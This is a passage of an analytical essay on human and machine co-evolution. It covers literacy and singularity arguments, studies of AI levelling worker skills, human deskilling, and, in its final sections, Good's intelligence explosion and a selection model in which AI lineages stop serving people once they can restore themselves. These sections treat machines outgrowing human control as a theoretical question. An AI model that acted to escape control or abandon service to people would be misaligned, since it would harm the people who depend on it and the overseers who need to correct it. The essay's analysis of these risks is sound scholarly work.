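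One of the two winning programs is now spreading through ordinary schools. The Audacious Project's *Imagine Worldwide* (2025), a funder's page, reports nine randomised trials of the program and a plan to reach more than four million pupils a year in Malawi, Sierra Leone and Tanzania by 2030. *Last Mile Education Technology* (Gray-Lobe et al., 2026), registered in April, describes a large trial in Malawi that will compare 150 and 300 minutes of tablet lessons a week with none. Teaching every child to read a sentence looks more achievable than it did in 2012, but it takes carefully made lessons in the child's language as well as a device.

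### What the last readers would add

The main objection in the thread is that universal literacy would hardly change the pace of progress. A commenter took the world literacy rate as 83.7 per cent, from the CIA's *World Factbook*. Raising it to 100 per cent would add about 20 per cent more readers. The commenter said that population growth of 1.1 per cent a year would add as many in about 18 years, which is what you get by dividing 20 by 1.1. With compounding it takes a little less:

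$$\frac{100}{83.7} \approx 1.195, \qquad \frac{\ln 1.195}{\ln 1.011} \approx 16 \text{ years}$$

On this view the world collected the technological benefits of literacy in the twentieth century, and what remains to be gained is humanitarian.

Population growth happens either way, so the readers gained through universal literacy would come on top of it. Universal literacy would bring the world to a given number of readers about sixteen years earlier than population growth alone, which is not much in a plan that takes centuries. Literacy has also risen since the thread. If the rate is now about 87 per cent, universal literacy would increase the number of readers by only 15 per cent.

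The three-coefficient model gives a similar result. If only people who can read benefit from machines, and they make up a share $f$ of humanity, then with $a = b = 0.1$ and $c = 0$ ability grows at a long-run rate of $0.1\sqrt{f}$ a year. Raising $f$ from 0.837 to 1 permanently shortens the doubling time from about 7.6 years to 6.9, which is hardly enough to start a singularity.

The post's author replied that some literate people may use their current advantage over the illiterate as an excuse to stop improving themselves, and that universal literacy would remove this excuse. A commenter answered that potential scientists do not see illiterate children in poor countries as competitors, which is hard to dispute.

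Another commenter pointed out that many people who can read would rather watch television. Someone in the thread replied that what matters is the people who would do something important if illiteracy did not prevent them. That is a fair point, but if talent is spread evenly, universal literacy would still raise the number of potential researchers by only a fifth.

The argument is stronger if the common level is set higher. Literacy alone does not equip people to do research, and one commenter thought that access to computers mattered more. Suppose that contributing to research takes a good secondary education, a computer and some free time, and that only a tenth of humanity has all three. In the same model, bringing everyone up to that level would cut the doubling time from about 22 years to seven. The tenth is an invented figure, but the example shows that the case for a common level depends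 heavily on what the level includes. A higher level would also take longer to reach.

People are still some way from reaching even the lower common level. Breazeal and colleagues wrote in 2016 that more than 57 million children had no school and another 100 million attended schools so inadequate that they would remain functionally illiterate.

### Rising in step

The claim about safety attracted more criticism. One commenter said it depends on everyone improving at the same time and at about the same rate, staying safe while modifying their own minds, and being well disposed towards each other to begin with. The commenter called this combination "very far-fetched".

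The author replied that the improvement would be slow and generally available. If it came through brain-computer interfaces, the technology's development would set the pace for everyone. Each doubling of IQ might take a decade or longer, "so that there's time for everyone to keep up".

But people don't always have what they are able to buy, and over such long periods small differences grow large. If two groups start at the same level, and one doubles its ability every ten years and the other every eleven, the first will be nearly twice as capable after a century and between six and seven times as capable after three. A slow process gives people time to catch up, but someone still has to make sure that they do.

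Others doubted that enhanced humans would be benign. The commenter who had listed the assumptions pointed to slavery and asked readers to imagine slavers two or three times as intelligent. The author accepted that some enhanced people would be dangerous, but expected benign people of about the same intelligence to outnumber them and keep them in check.

This answer works fairly well against a would-be tyrant, but less well against a wrong that most people accept, as many societies accepted slavery. It also doesn't address a single destructive act. Another commenter thought that offensive technology was far ahead of defensive technology. If so, the majority might act too late to stop an attacker.

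The remaining objection is that machines will reach the singularity before people do. The author admitted in the post that someone would probably build a more traditional AI along the way. When a commenter said that machines were doubling in power every year or so, the author answered that they were getting faster but showed no signs of intelligence, which seemed to need another, unknown factor. The author added that machines would quickly outpace humanity once someone identified that factor.

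The plan therefore works only if nobody finds the missing factor for centuries. That now looks unlikely, because today's systems can write reports and advise businesses, whatever they still lack. A revised argument, in which AI helps bring people up to a common level, is more plausible.

### One large mind or many better ones

A commenter in the thread noticed that the author expected each person's intelligence to double, not just humanity's combined intelligence. The commenter compared humanity to a computer with many processors, where each person is a processor and the internet and written documents link them. Teaching the last sixth of humanity to read would add processors but would not make the others faster. The commenter also thought that people in rich, literate countries were probably already near the limit of what food, schooling and reading can do for one person's IQ.

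The post seems to move from making humanity more capable to making each person more capable without explaining how. More readers could lead to more discoveries, but somebody would still have to discover how to improve a brain, or turn the discoveries into tools that people can use. Another commenter observed that everyone starts learning from scratch, and that mathematicians already spend much of their lives learning the skills to tackle a hard problem. The author answered that people would rely more on computers, such as programs that prove theorems automatically. This resembles Engelbart's view that the gain belongs to the person and the tools together.

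The idea of a collective mind is older than the internet. In *World Brain* (1938), the novelist H. G. Wells called for a permanent, constantly revised world encyclopaedia that would give everyone access to the sum of human knowledge. The Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin believed that human minds were converging into a single layer of thought around the Earth, and would eventually reach a spiritual unity that he called the Omega Point. More recently, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen has described people and their computers as parts of a "global brain". Wells comes closest to the LessWrong post, because people would need to be able to read to get much use from his encyclopaedia.

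An article in The Conversation uses Heylighen's idea to argue that machines are unlikely to leave people behind. It says we should compare AI with humanity as a whole, including its libraries and networks, rather than with one unaided brain. By that comparison, a singularity is much further off, and the collective intelligence of the species has "no obvious ceiling". The comparison is reasonable, but machines can use the same libraries and networks. The article also predicted that engineers would keep building machines for tasks people do poorly, but chatbots now do a good deal of writing that people do well.

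A collective mind can also become more capable while its human members matter less. Edge's *Not Machines Plural, Machine Singular* welcomes a future in which people and machines form one connected brain, with people as its neurons, but accepts that the distinctively human contribution "will gradually fade". The safety claim in the LessWrong post would then fail, because it relies on many people each being capable enough to restrain the others.

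### Does AI level people?

To bring people up to a common level, AI has to help weaker performers more than stronger ones. Economists have found this pattern, called skill levelling, in several kinds of work.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant. According to the summary in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), the agents resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained about 30 to 34 per cent, and the most experienced gained little. A likely explanation is that the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents to everyone else.

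Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, assigned writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals and gave half of them ChatGPT, which cut the average time by 40 per cent. The quality of the work rose by 18 per cent and inequality between the workers fell, according to the published abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023).

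Workers in the same job tend to have similar schooling, so these studies cannot reveal much about gaps in education. Cruces and colleagues tested those gaps directly in late 2025. They recruited 1,174 Argentine adults and divided them into people who had completed more than half of a degree and people who had not. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss, used several sources to work out what was going wrong in a business, and wrote a reply. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant.

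Without AI, the better-educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. AI raised the better-educated group's scores by 0.834 and the less educated group's by 1.242, so the gap shrank to 0.139, a quarter of its former size. Both groups then answered questions about the task without AI. Among those who had used AI on the task, the gap was 0.200, so AI had narrowed the difference in their work more than the difference in how well they answered without it.

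*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a theory of when to expect levelling. In tasks such as writing, AI produces much the same output whoever uses it, so it adds a common baseline to everyone's work. In analytical tasks such as difficult medical diagnosis, it amplifies the judgement of experienced people and may widen the gap. Some invented scores illustrate these two cases and a third, in which people hand in the better of their own work and the machine's.

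| Effect of AI | Weaker worker | Stronger worker | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 80 | 40 | 2.0 |
| Adds 30 points | 70 | 110 | 40 | 1.6 |
| Multiplies the score by 1.5 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 2.0 |
| Offers work worth 75 points | 75 | 80 | 5 | 1.1 |

The Argentine results look most like a mild version of the last row, since adding the same amount to both groups would have left the gap in points unchanged. The task was fairly analytical, which suggests that the line between levelling and amplifying will move as AI improves.

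*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes a five-month experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya, some of whom received a business adviser built on GPT-4. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear average effect on revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent.

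The weaker and stronger entrepreneurs asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. According to the review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), the weaker ones tended to follow generic recommendations, while the stronger ones chose advice that suited their business. A customer-support agent can use a suggested reply largely unchanged, but an entrepreneur has to judge which suggestions are worth the money. If this explains the difference, equal access to AI will not bring people to a common level unless they are also somewhat equal in judgement.

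Other results are mixed too. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which experienced developers made most of the gains, although three field experiments with 4,867 developers had found larger effects among the less experienced. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that an AI assistant at the Chinese company Alibaba improved customer-service conversations but did not resolve more problems, and that it disrupted the work of the best agents. That would narrow the gap partly by holding back the strongest workers, which does not support an argument that depends on having more good minds. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) found a similar pattern in pay, with exposure to AI helping less educated workers and reducing the extra wages of the highly educated.

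Levelling can also make people's work more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, let some short-story writers take ideas from an AI model. Readers judged their stories more creative and enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But these stories resembled each other more than stories written without AI did.

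This matters because the LessWrong post wanted more readers partly so that they would ask questions nobody had yet thought of. A standard formula shows how quickly likeness can cancel out numbers. If $N$ people estimate something and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as accurate as that of

$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent people. When $\rho$ is 0.1, a thousand people are worth about ten, and adding another two hundred makes almost no difference. The formula applies to averaged estimates and not to inventions, for which one original person may be enough.

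The effect may also depend on who controls the tools. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* studied people who make images with AI. When the closed-source image generator Midjourney first appeared, a small group kept contributing most of the new ideas. More people began contributing after the arrival of open-source tools, which anyone can modify.

The larger limitation of this research is that nobody in either study was below the minimum level described in the LessWrong post. Noy and Zhang's professionals had degrees, and even the less educated Argentines had finished secondary school and owned or could use a computer. The results are therefore better evidence about differences above that minimum than about how to reach it.

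Where people live also affects how much they gain from AI. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) examined 12.8 million new Chinese firms and found that more people started businesses after the release of ChatGPT. Small and first-time founders accounted for the whole increase, but it was concentrated in regions that already had more people with AI skills. AI may therefore have helped beginners in those regions catch up with established founders while leaving beginners elsewhere further behind.

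## The case that people sink to the level of machines

Skill levelling can hold back the strong as well as help the weak. Similarly, human-machine parity, the point at which people and machines perform alike on a given measure, can come about because machines get better or because people get worse. Several writers worry more that people will get worse, and they expect a negative $a$ in the three-coefficient model.

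### A test that cuts both ways

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, then decides which is which. He predicted that by 2000 the judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questions. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran five-minute versions of this test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. When they told GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, to adopt a humanlike persona, judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. Judges who saw no difference would have picked the machine about half the time, so these judges saw a difference but misread it.

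Long before GPT-4.5, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that a machine might pass the Turing test because the person judging it has become more like a machine. In *Agents of Alienation*, he wrote that the test is flawed as an experiment because it measures how well a judge can tell people from machines, yet everyone assumes that people are more flexible than computers. The judge is therefore the part of the experiment most likely to change. In *Lanier's Law* (2004), he turned this into a rule: no test of this sort can show whether a computer has got smarter or the person using it has got stupider, usually by lowering or narrowing their standards of human excellence. He shortened this to "the Turing test cuts both ways" in his book *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), as quoted in The New Atlantis.

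Lanier also described how people lower themselves. They defer to a program because someone has told them it is smart. They start to think of it as a person, and then of themselves as something like the program. After that they limit themselves to what the program can represent, so that music, for example, becomes whatever fits into MIDI, a digital format for storing notes. If the program also models its user, people begin to behave in ways that fit the model. Lanier suggested watching owners of the Newton, an early handheld computer from Apple, contort themselves to take simple notes.

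In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier wrote that a small Turing test takes place whenever someone puts up with stupid software. Americans borrow money they don't need because the programs that calculate credit ratings give better scores to people with a record of borrowing. In his view, they make themselves stupid so that the software will seem smart.

The credit-rating example is weaker than it looks. Borrowing to improve a credit rating may be a waste of effort, but someone who does it understands the rating program rather well. Lanier tends not to distinguish between changes in what people accept as intelligent, how they behave, and what they are able to do. Only the last is a loss of ability. A commenter at The New Atlantis made a similar point about ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a therapist with simple verbal tricks. Listeners always supply much of the meaning in a conversation,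 and people who expected a therapist interpreted ELIZA's replies as a therapist's. The commenter took this as evidence of how conversation works, not of how intelligent those people were.

Standards can also rise. Ray Kurzweil, in *One Half an Argument*, a reply to Lanier, complained that once a computer achieves some goal of artificial intelligence, people stop counting the achievement as artificial intelligence and call it a useful technique. Both men may be right, since a sceptical expert can keep raising the bar while a tired customer accepts any automated system that answers the phone.

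One of Lanier's predictions has not held up well. He argued in *Mindless Thought Experiments* that users who believe a program is intelligent will change themselves instead of complaining, so its designers get worse feedback and the program improves more slowly. In the model, this would reduce $b$, the human contribution to machines. The mechanism is plausible, but chatbots have improved very quickly even though firms have sold them as artificial intelligence for years.

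### The same gap from different causes

An example with invented numbers shows what Lanier got right. Suppose people start with a score of 100 on some test of ability and a machine starts with 40.

| People's yearly change | Machine's yearly change | Year they meet | Score when they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +10 | 6 | 100 |
| −2 | +10 | 5 | 90 |
| +5 | +10 | 12 | 160 |
| −10 | None | 6 | 40 |

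If people's score changes by $g$ a year and the machine's by $m$, the gap of 60 points closes after

$$t = \frac{60}{m - g}$$

years. Only the difference between $m$ and $g$ matters. In the first and last rows the gap is the same in every year (60, then 50, then 40 and so on), so a judge who only compares people with machines would get identical results. Yet people keep all their ability in the first case and lose more than half of it in the last. In the third row, parity arrives late and finds people much more capable than they were. The news that a machine has matched people therefore doesn't tell us who moved.

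To find out whether people are sinking to the level of machines, we need to compare them with something that doesn't change. Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, which could serve this purpose because its script can stay the same. If judges in 2035 mistake it for a person more often than judges did in 2025, the judges must have changed. But they might be as intelligent as before, since clumsy replies could start to seem human once people expect computers to be fluent. An exam with the same questions each year would measure ability more directly.

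### How a job becomes simple enough for a machine

In *Intelligence is not Artificial*, Piero Scaruffi (2018), who writes about cognitive science, defined the "Turing Point" as the moment when machines are as smart as people. He noted that machines can reach it by becoming smarter, or people by becoming less smart. He suggested that civilisation might pass through three stages: stupid machines alongside intelligent people, then intelligent machines alongside intelligent people, and finally intelligent machines alongside stupid people.

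The last stage fits poorly with Scaruffi's claim that in fifty years machines had only become faster, cheaper and able to store more. If that were true, a fall in human ability would leave both people and machines stupid. The claim was doubtful even in 2018, after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, and it is hard to defend now that machines can pass for people in conversation.

His account of how machines replace people is better. He argued that technology is often the effect of a loss of skill, not its cause. First an organisation introduces rules that make a task like serving fast food or answering a question about a bank balance simple and uniform. The worker then needs much less skill. Once the job consists of following a routine, a machine that can follow it is good enough.

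In the invented scores, the machine starts at 40 and gains 10 points a year, so by year 4 it can take over a job that requires 80. If the employer rewrites the job so that 50 is enough, it can take over in year 1, when people still score 100 and the machine is five years from matching them. Only the job has changed; people are no less capable, and the machine is no better than expected. Any decline in people's ability comes later, when those who no longer do the task fall out of practice.

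This helps to explain why fairly limited machines can replace capable people, but it does not show that people in general become less intelligent. Rules often exist for good reasons, as traffic laws do, and a worker whose job has become simpler may use the spare effort on something harder. Scaruffi's evidence for a general decline is mostly anecdotal. He had seen speakers abandon a talk because their slides would not load, and he thought our grandparents were better at multiplying, finding their way and mending shoes. He expected the average person to lose the ability to cross a street without a traffic light well before a robot acquired it, but nobody seems to have tested that.

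### The soft singularity

In *The Soft Singularity*, the writer Roy Christopher uses the title phrase to mean the point at which technology overcomes human weaknesses, before it overcomes human strengths. He took the idea from Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, who described it in the documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020).

Harris had explained the idea in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee. As a child magician, he learned that a magician can fool someone with a doctorate in astrophysics without knowing any astrophysics, just by knowing the audience's weaknesses. Harris said that apps work in the same way. A feed that never ends removes the cue to stop, and a count of likes makes people want more attention from others. On the invented scale, if a score of 60 is enough to exploit a human weakness, the machine reaches that score in year 2, four years before it matches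 people.

In this version people need not decline, since the weakness was there from the start. But Harris also said there are two ways to control behaviour. A company can build better models to predict what will influence people, or it can simplify people so that they are easier to predict. He believed technology firms were doing both, and he called the result "human downgrading". The second method would make people more like machines. Most of his testimony, though, is about attention, mood and politics, so it is better evidence of influence than of lost ability.

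Christopher's own examples are people who stand still on escalators, stop pedalling on electric bicycles and rely on a spellchecker instead of learning to spell. In each case a tool that could add to a person's effort replaces it. People do this to save themselves trouble, without a company having to exploit a weakness. Someone who stands on an escalator can still climb stairs, so these examples support the case for decline only if the habit lasts long enough to weaken the ability, which seems likelier for spelling than for climbing stairs.

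### Testing people for machine-like behaviour

In *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), the law professor Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger tried to make the general worry testable by proposing a Turing test run from the human side. An observer questions people and simple machines, and the experimenters look for people whom the observer cannot tell from the machines. The people behave normally, and nobody programs the machines to deceive. The simple machines also provide a fixed point of comparison, which the ordinary Turing test lacks.

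When a person is mistaken for a machine, it is still necessary to work out why it happened and whether it is bad. In one Turing test competition, judges classified Cynthia Clay, an expert on Shakespeare, as a computer three times. At least one of them thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare, so the mistake was obviously not a sign that she had stopped thinking. In 2014 a *New York Times* writer suspected that an American Express call-centre worker was a computer, partly because English was the worker's second language. Frischmann and Selinger suspect that the heavily scripted job also contributed. If so, the call centre helped make a person seem like a machine without making that person any less able.

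Their book describes four tests:

- *Arithmetic.* People are slow and make mistakes, while machines rarely do. Someone who kept up with a machine would have an unusual talent and would be no less human for it.
- *Random numbers.* People asked for random numbers tend to avoid repeating themselves, while a simple program follows a fixed procedure. Matching the program would not mean much either.
- *Common sense.* People share a great deal of everyday knowledge that programmers find hard to write down. Someone who seemed to lack it would give cause for concern.
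- *Rationality.* People depart from economists' rules of consistent choice in well-known ways. If their surroundings corrected every departure, they might become as predictable as machines.

John Danaher (2016), in *Reverse Turing Tests*, gives examples of the last two from Frischmann's earlier work. Drivers trust a navigation app so much that they ignore obvious signs that they are going the wrong way. Many American employers automatically enrol staff in a pension plan, so those who do nothing still save for retirement.

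The pension example shows why machine-like behaviour is a poor measure of decline. The employee ends up with what a perfectly rational planner would have chosen, and is probably better off. But the scheme works because people tend to leave things as they are, so the employee gets this result without any reasoning. Acting like a machine can even be a skill. Kevin Kelly pointed out on his blog, The Technium, that some dancers imitate robots better than any robot could.

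The common-sense test comes closest to measuring what Lanier and Scaruffi fear, and Frischmann accidentally ran a rough version of it. In *Reversing Turing*, he describes changing his birthday on Facebook to a random date because the notifications annoyed him. On the false date, he received many greetings, including two from close relatives who knew his real birthday. This is only an anecdote, and the relatives may have been busy. But it has an advantage over most examples in this debate, because Frischmann knew the right answer and could see that his relatives had followed the prompt instead of their own knowledge.

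Frischmann's other example is people who click "I agree" on an online contract without reading it. He thinks this trains them to respond like robots. Clicking without reading may also be sensible, because reading every contract would take a long time and a customer who objects to a clause usually cannot change it.

### When a lost skill matters

Scaruffi himself offered one reply to the case for decline. He accepted that people lost some of their memory skills when they invented writing, but they could then store far more knowledge and spread it faster. He also wrote that having worse memories does not make literate people dumber than illiterate people. However, he complained that we assume the exchange was worth it without ever seeing the alternative, although each new tool weakened another skill and created a need for further tools.

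The philosopher Andy Clark would question whether anything has been lost. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), he and David Chalmers imagined two people on their way to a museum. Inga remembers the address. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and looks it up in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, so it should count as part of his mind. To count, it has to be reliably at hand and easy to consult, and Otto has to trust its contents. By this reasoning, a driver with a navigation app can still find the way, and testing the driver without the phone is a mistake.

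Clark's argument works best for a tool like Otto's notebook, which contains what Otto wrote and stays the same until he changes it. A navigation app belongs to a company, which can alter or withdraw it. The more automatically drivers trust the app, the better it meets Clark's conditions, but the more likely they are to follow it past a road-closed sign.

How much this matters depends on how often people have to manage alone. Suppose a tool raises a person's score from 100 to 150, but without practice the unaided score drops to 60. If the tool fails a share $q$ of the time, the average score is

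$$150(1-q) + 60q = 150 - 90q$$

which stays above 100 until the tool fails about 56 per cent of the time. On average, then, even a very unreliable tool is worth having. Averages are misleading when a single failure can be disastrous, however. A speaker whose slides won't load gives a worse talk, but a pilot whose autopilot fails needs the old skill in full at that moment.

A lost skill therefore matters if people still need it or if it supports other skills. Few people would suffer from losing calligraphy, but Scaruffi thought navigation was different. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the idea of a cognitive map, a mental picture that people and other higher animals use to find their way. Scaruffi combined this with the linguist George Lakoff's theory that all thinking grows out of physical metaphors. He argued that if people stop exploring, they will stop forming cognitive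 maps, and may then be unable to enjoy a novel or discover a scientific theory. This argument relies on several conjectures. People who follow a phone through a strange city still find their way around their own homes and offices, and it is far from clear that abstract thought depends on navigating streets.

A more solid reason to keep a skill is that people need it to check the machine. The Fortnightly Review's *The Wonders of Man in the Age of Simulations* cites the financial crisis as one illustration of Lanier's argument, since bankers had relied beforehand on computer-guided risk models and complex products they could not understand. The Kenyan entrepreneurs with an AI adviser faced a smaller version of the same problem. People who cannot judge a machine's output cannot correct it, so losing this skill would make them less able to help improve machines and to benefit from the ones they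 have.

### Telling decline from a change of skills

Researchers have begun to measure what people can still do after using AI. Scaruffi and Clark would both expect lower scores without the tool, so such scores alone aren't enough to decide between their views. Other observations would distinguish between them better.

| What researchers could observe | If people are declining | If their skills are changing |
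|---|---|---|
| Performance without the tool | Worse | Worse |
| Performance with the tool | No better than people once managed alone | Clearly better |
| Related tasks where the tool is no help | Worse | As good as before, or better |
| Response when the tool is wrong | People accept the mistake | People usually notice it |
| Response to renewed practice | The skill returns slowly or not at all | The skill returns quickly |

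Someone might do much better work with a tool and also become worse at spotting its mistakes. In that case it would make sense to keep using the tool and practise checking its output.

These comparisons need the same tasks over time and a similar group of people who don't use the tool. Such a group may become hard to find. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) raised this problem for recommender systems, which he said would need data on people who were not influenced by the systems' own suggestions. Studies of ability have the same problem once everyone has grown up with the tool. Researchers can take navigation apps away from a random group of adults for a few months, but this cannot show what those adults would have learned as children without the apps. Researchers will therefore get the clearest answers about a new tool if they test people before most of them have started to use it.

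## The case that machines outgrow the partnership

As long as machines rely on human research and correction, they will improve more slowly if people lose abilities. Some writers argue that this reliance will end. Machine progress would then no longer depend on whether people were gaining or losing abilities.

### The last invention

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, I. J. Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could be used to design a better one, and that people would then no longer need to work. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He said the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

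Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested how engineers might build a machine that could design a better one. They would start with a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Science would then advance explosively, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, but engineers could avoid this problem by letting it improve itself. Good guessed that the date would be 1978.

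Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the main hope for explosive progress would be specially bred men and women. The ceiling might then last only until those people worked on the problem. This resembles Hsu's loop between genetics and machine learning, but Good thought there was probably no ceiling.

The best-known version of the argument is in Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has five steps:

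1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

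The first step is only a definition, though Good separately thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. The second step is hard to dispute. The third is plausible too, since people would have designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and a better designer should be able to improve on their work. The fourth requires each machine to find improvements about as large as the last, and sceptics doubt that they will. It also requires someone to build what the machines design, and as long as people run the chip factories and power stations, the designs will have to wait for them.

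The condition in the fifth step is often left out. *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, a collection on organism.earth, for example, cuts the sentence off before it. Vinge quoted the condition but thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be a tool for people than people are tools for rabbits or chimpanzees.

If Good is right, co-evolution ends because influence no longer runs both ways. In the three-coefficient model, people add $bH$ to machine progress each year and machines add $cM$, so the human share of that progress is

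$$\frac{bH}{bH + cM}$$

With $a$ and $b$ at 0.1 and $c$ at 0.3, this share starts at 25 per cent, falls to 12 per cent after five years and settles at about 9 per cent, even though people keep becoming more capable. If people don't improve at all, it falls towards zero. Machines would then improve at almost the same speed whether a country transformed its schools or let them collapse. People would still have to adapt to machines, but machines would adapt to people only if something else caused them to.

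### Why machines might be kind

The novelist Samuel Butler proposed such a reason about a century earlier in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper that is at least partly a joke. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people had played the part that natural selection plays among plants and animals. Clocks, for instance, might go extinct if everyone switched to watches. Butler thought people were creating their own successors and would in time become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

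He expected this to be quite pleasant. He wrote that we treat our animals kindly on the whole, and that it is reasonable to suppose machines will treat us the same way, because they depend on us as much as we depend on animals. Machines would need people to feed and repair them, help them reproduce, and turn their dead into new machines.

Butler saw that this depended on machines being unable to reproduce on their own. He admitted that machinery already helped to make machinery, but thought that "the days of flirtation, courtship, and matrimony" between machines were very remote. He ended the letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. He wrote that if people could not bring themselves to do it, that would prove they were already slaves.

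His comparison with animals also supports a less comforting conclusion, that being needed seems to protect a species only while the need lasts and does not necessarily protect individual animals. A farmer who depends on sheep has a reason to keep a flock but may still slaughter most of it. People kept far fewer horses once they had tractors and cars.

### When serving people pays

Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT turned Butler's conjecture into a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a draft from November. They ask when natural selection among AI systems would favour those that benefit people. The machines in the model don't have to want anything, because systems that make more copies of themselves become more common regardless.

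Each individual in the model is an AI instance, defined as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances with the same inherited policy, such as those of one AI model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In each generation, an instance can spend all its resources on making more instances, or divert some of those resources to providing a service to people, such as public health or infrastructure maintenance.

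At first sight, selection should eliminate AI lineages' service to people. That service may make people richer and better able to support AI, but lineages that gave nothing share the benefit without the effort of providing it. Service can survive only if it gives the lineage that provides it some advantage over the others.

Lo and Zhao argue that shared failures give machines a reason to keep serving people. Instances of one lineage may use the same trained model, data centres and power supply, so one fault can disable them all. Many agents can be running at once: in September 2026, OpenAI reported using about 10,000 simultaneously on a single mathematical problem. After such a failure, the lineage needs someone to restore it. If people prefer to restore the instances that have served them, serving people improves an instance's chance of being restored.

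| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $f$ | Share of a lineage's instances that serve people |
| $k$ | Cost of serving, as a share of an instance's resources (Lo and Zhao's $c$) |
| $p$ | Probability of a shared failure in one cycle |
| $m$ | New instances that a non-serving instance produces in a normal cycle |
| $s$ | Accuracy of human targeting: the probability that people restore an instance that served them |
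| $h_H$ | Instances that people restore, for each one they choose to help |
| $h_A$ | Instances that the lineage restores by itself, for each one it had |

People restore an instance that did not serve them with probability $1-s$. An accuracy of one half therefore means that they help both kinds equally, and $r = 2s - 1$ measures how strongly they favour the ones that served. Without any payment for service in normal cycles, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

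$$G(f) = p\log\big[(1-s)h_H + h_A + f r h_H\big] + (1-p)\log\big[m(1-fk)\big]$$

The first term covers cycles with a failure, in which service helps the lineage, and the second covers normal cycles, in which service slows its growth. The terms use logarithms because growth compounds. A lineage that grows by half in each of forty-nine cycles and loses everything in the fiftieth ends with nothing, even though its average growth per cycle is high.

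Selection favours the value of $f$ that makes $G$ largest. In the simplest case people always choose correctly ($s = 1$) and the lineage cannot restore itself at all ($h_A = 0$). The part of $G$ that depends on $f$ is then $p\log f + (1-p)\log(1-fk)$, which is largest when

$$\frac{p}{f} = \frac{(1-p)k}{1-fk}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{p}{k}$$

(or $f = 1$ if $p/k$ is greater than one).

In one of the paper's numerical cases, a shared failure happens in 2 per cent of cycles and serving people takes 10 per cent of an instance's resources. Selection then favours a lineage in which 20 per cent of instances serve. Over fifty cycles with one failure, a lineage in which no instances serve disappears. If every instance serves, the lineage survives undamaged but grows more slowly in the other cycles. The lineage with 20 per cent serving shrinks by four fifths in the failure, but still ends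 up about thirteen times as large as the one in which every instance serves.

### Two thresholds

People make mistakes, and lineages may find ways to restore themselves. With both included, the favoured share becomes

$$f^* = \frac{p}{k} - (1-p)\frac{1-s}{r} - (1-p)\frac{h_A/h_H}{r}$$

or zero if this is negative. The second term is the help that reaches instances which did nothing for people. The third is the lineage's own ability to recover, which makes human help less valuable. In the same case ($p = 0.02$, $k = 0.10$), the formula gives these shares:

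| Accuracy of human targeting | Self-restoration relative to human restoration ($h_A/h_H$) | Share that serves people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 85% | 0 | None |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 95% | 0.10 | 4% |
| 100% | 0.25 | None |

There are two thresholds here. Even when a lineage cannot restore itself at all, service disappears unless people target their help with an accuracy above

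$$\frac{(1-p)k + p}{(1-p)k + 2p}$$

which is about 86 per cent in this case. And even when people never make a mistake, service disappears once $h_A/h_H$ reaches

$$\frac{p}{(1-p)k}$$

or about 0.20. So the machines don't have to become independent for Butler's protection to fail. They only have to be able to do for themselves a fifth of what people can do for them.

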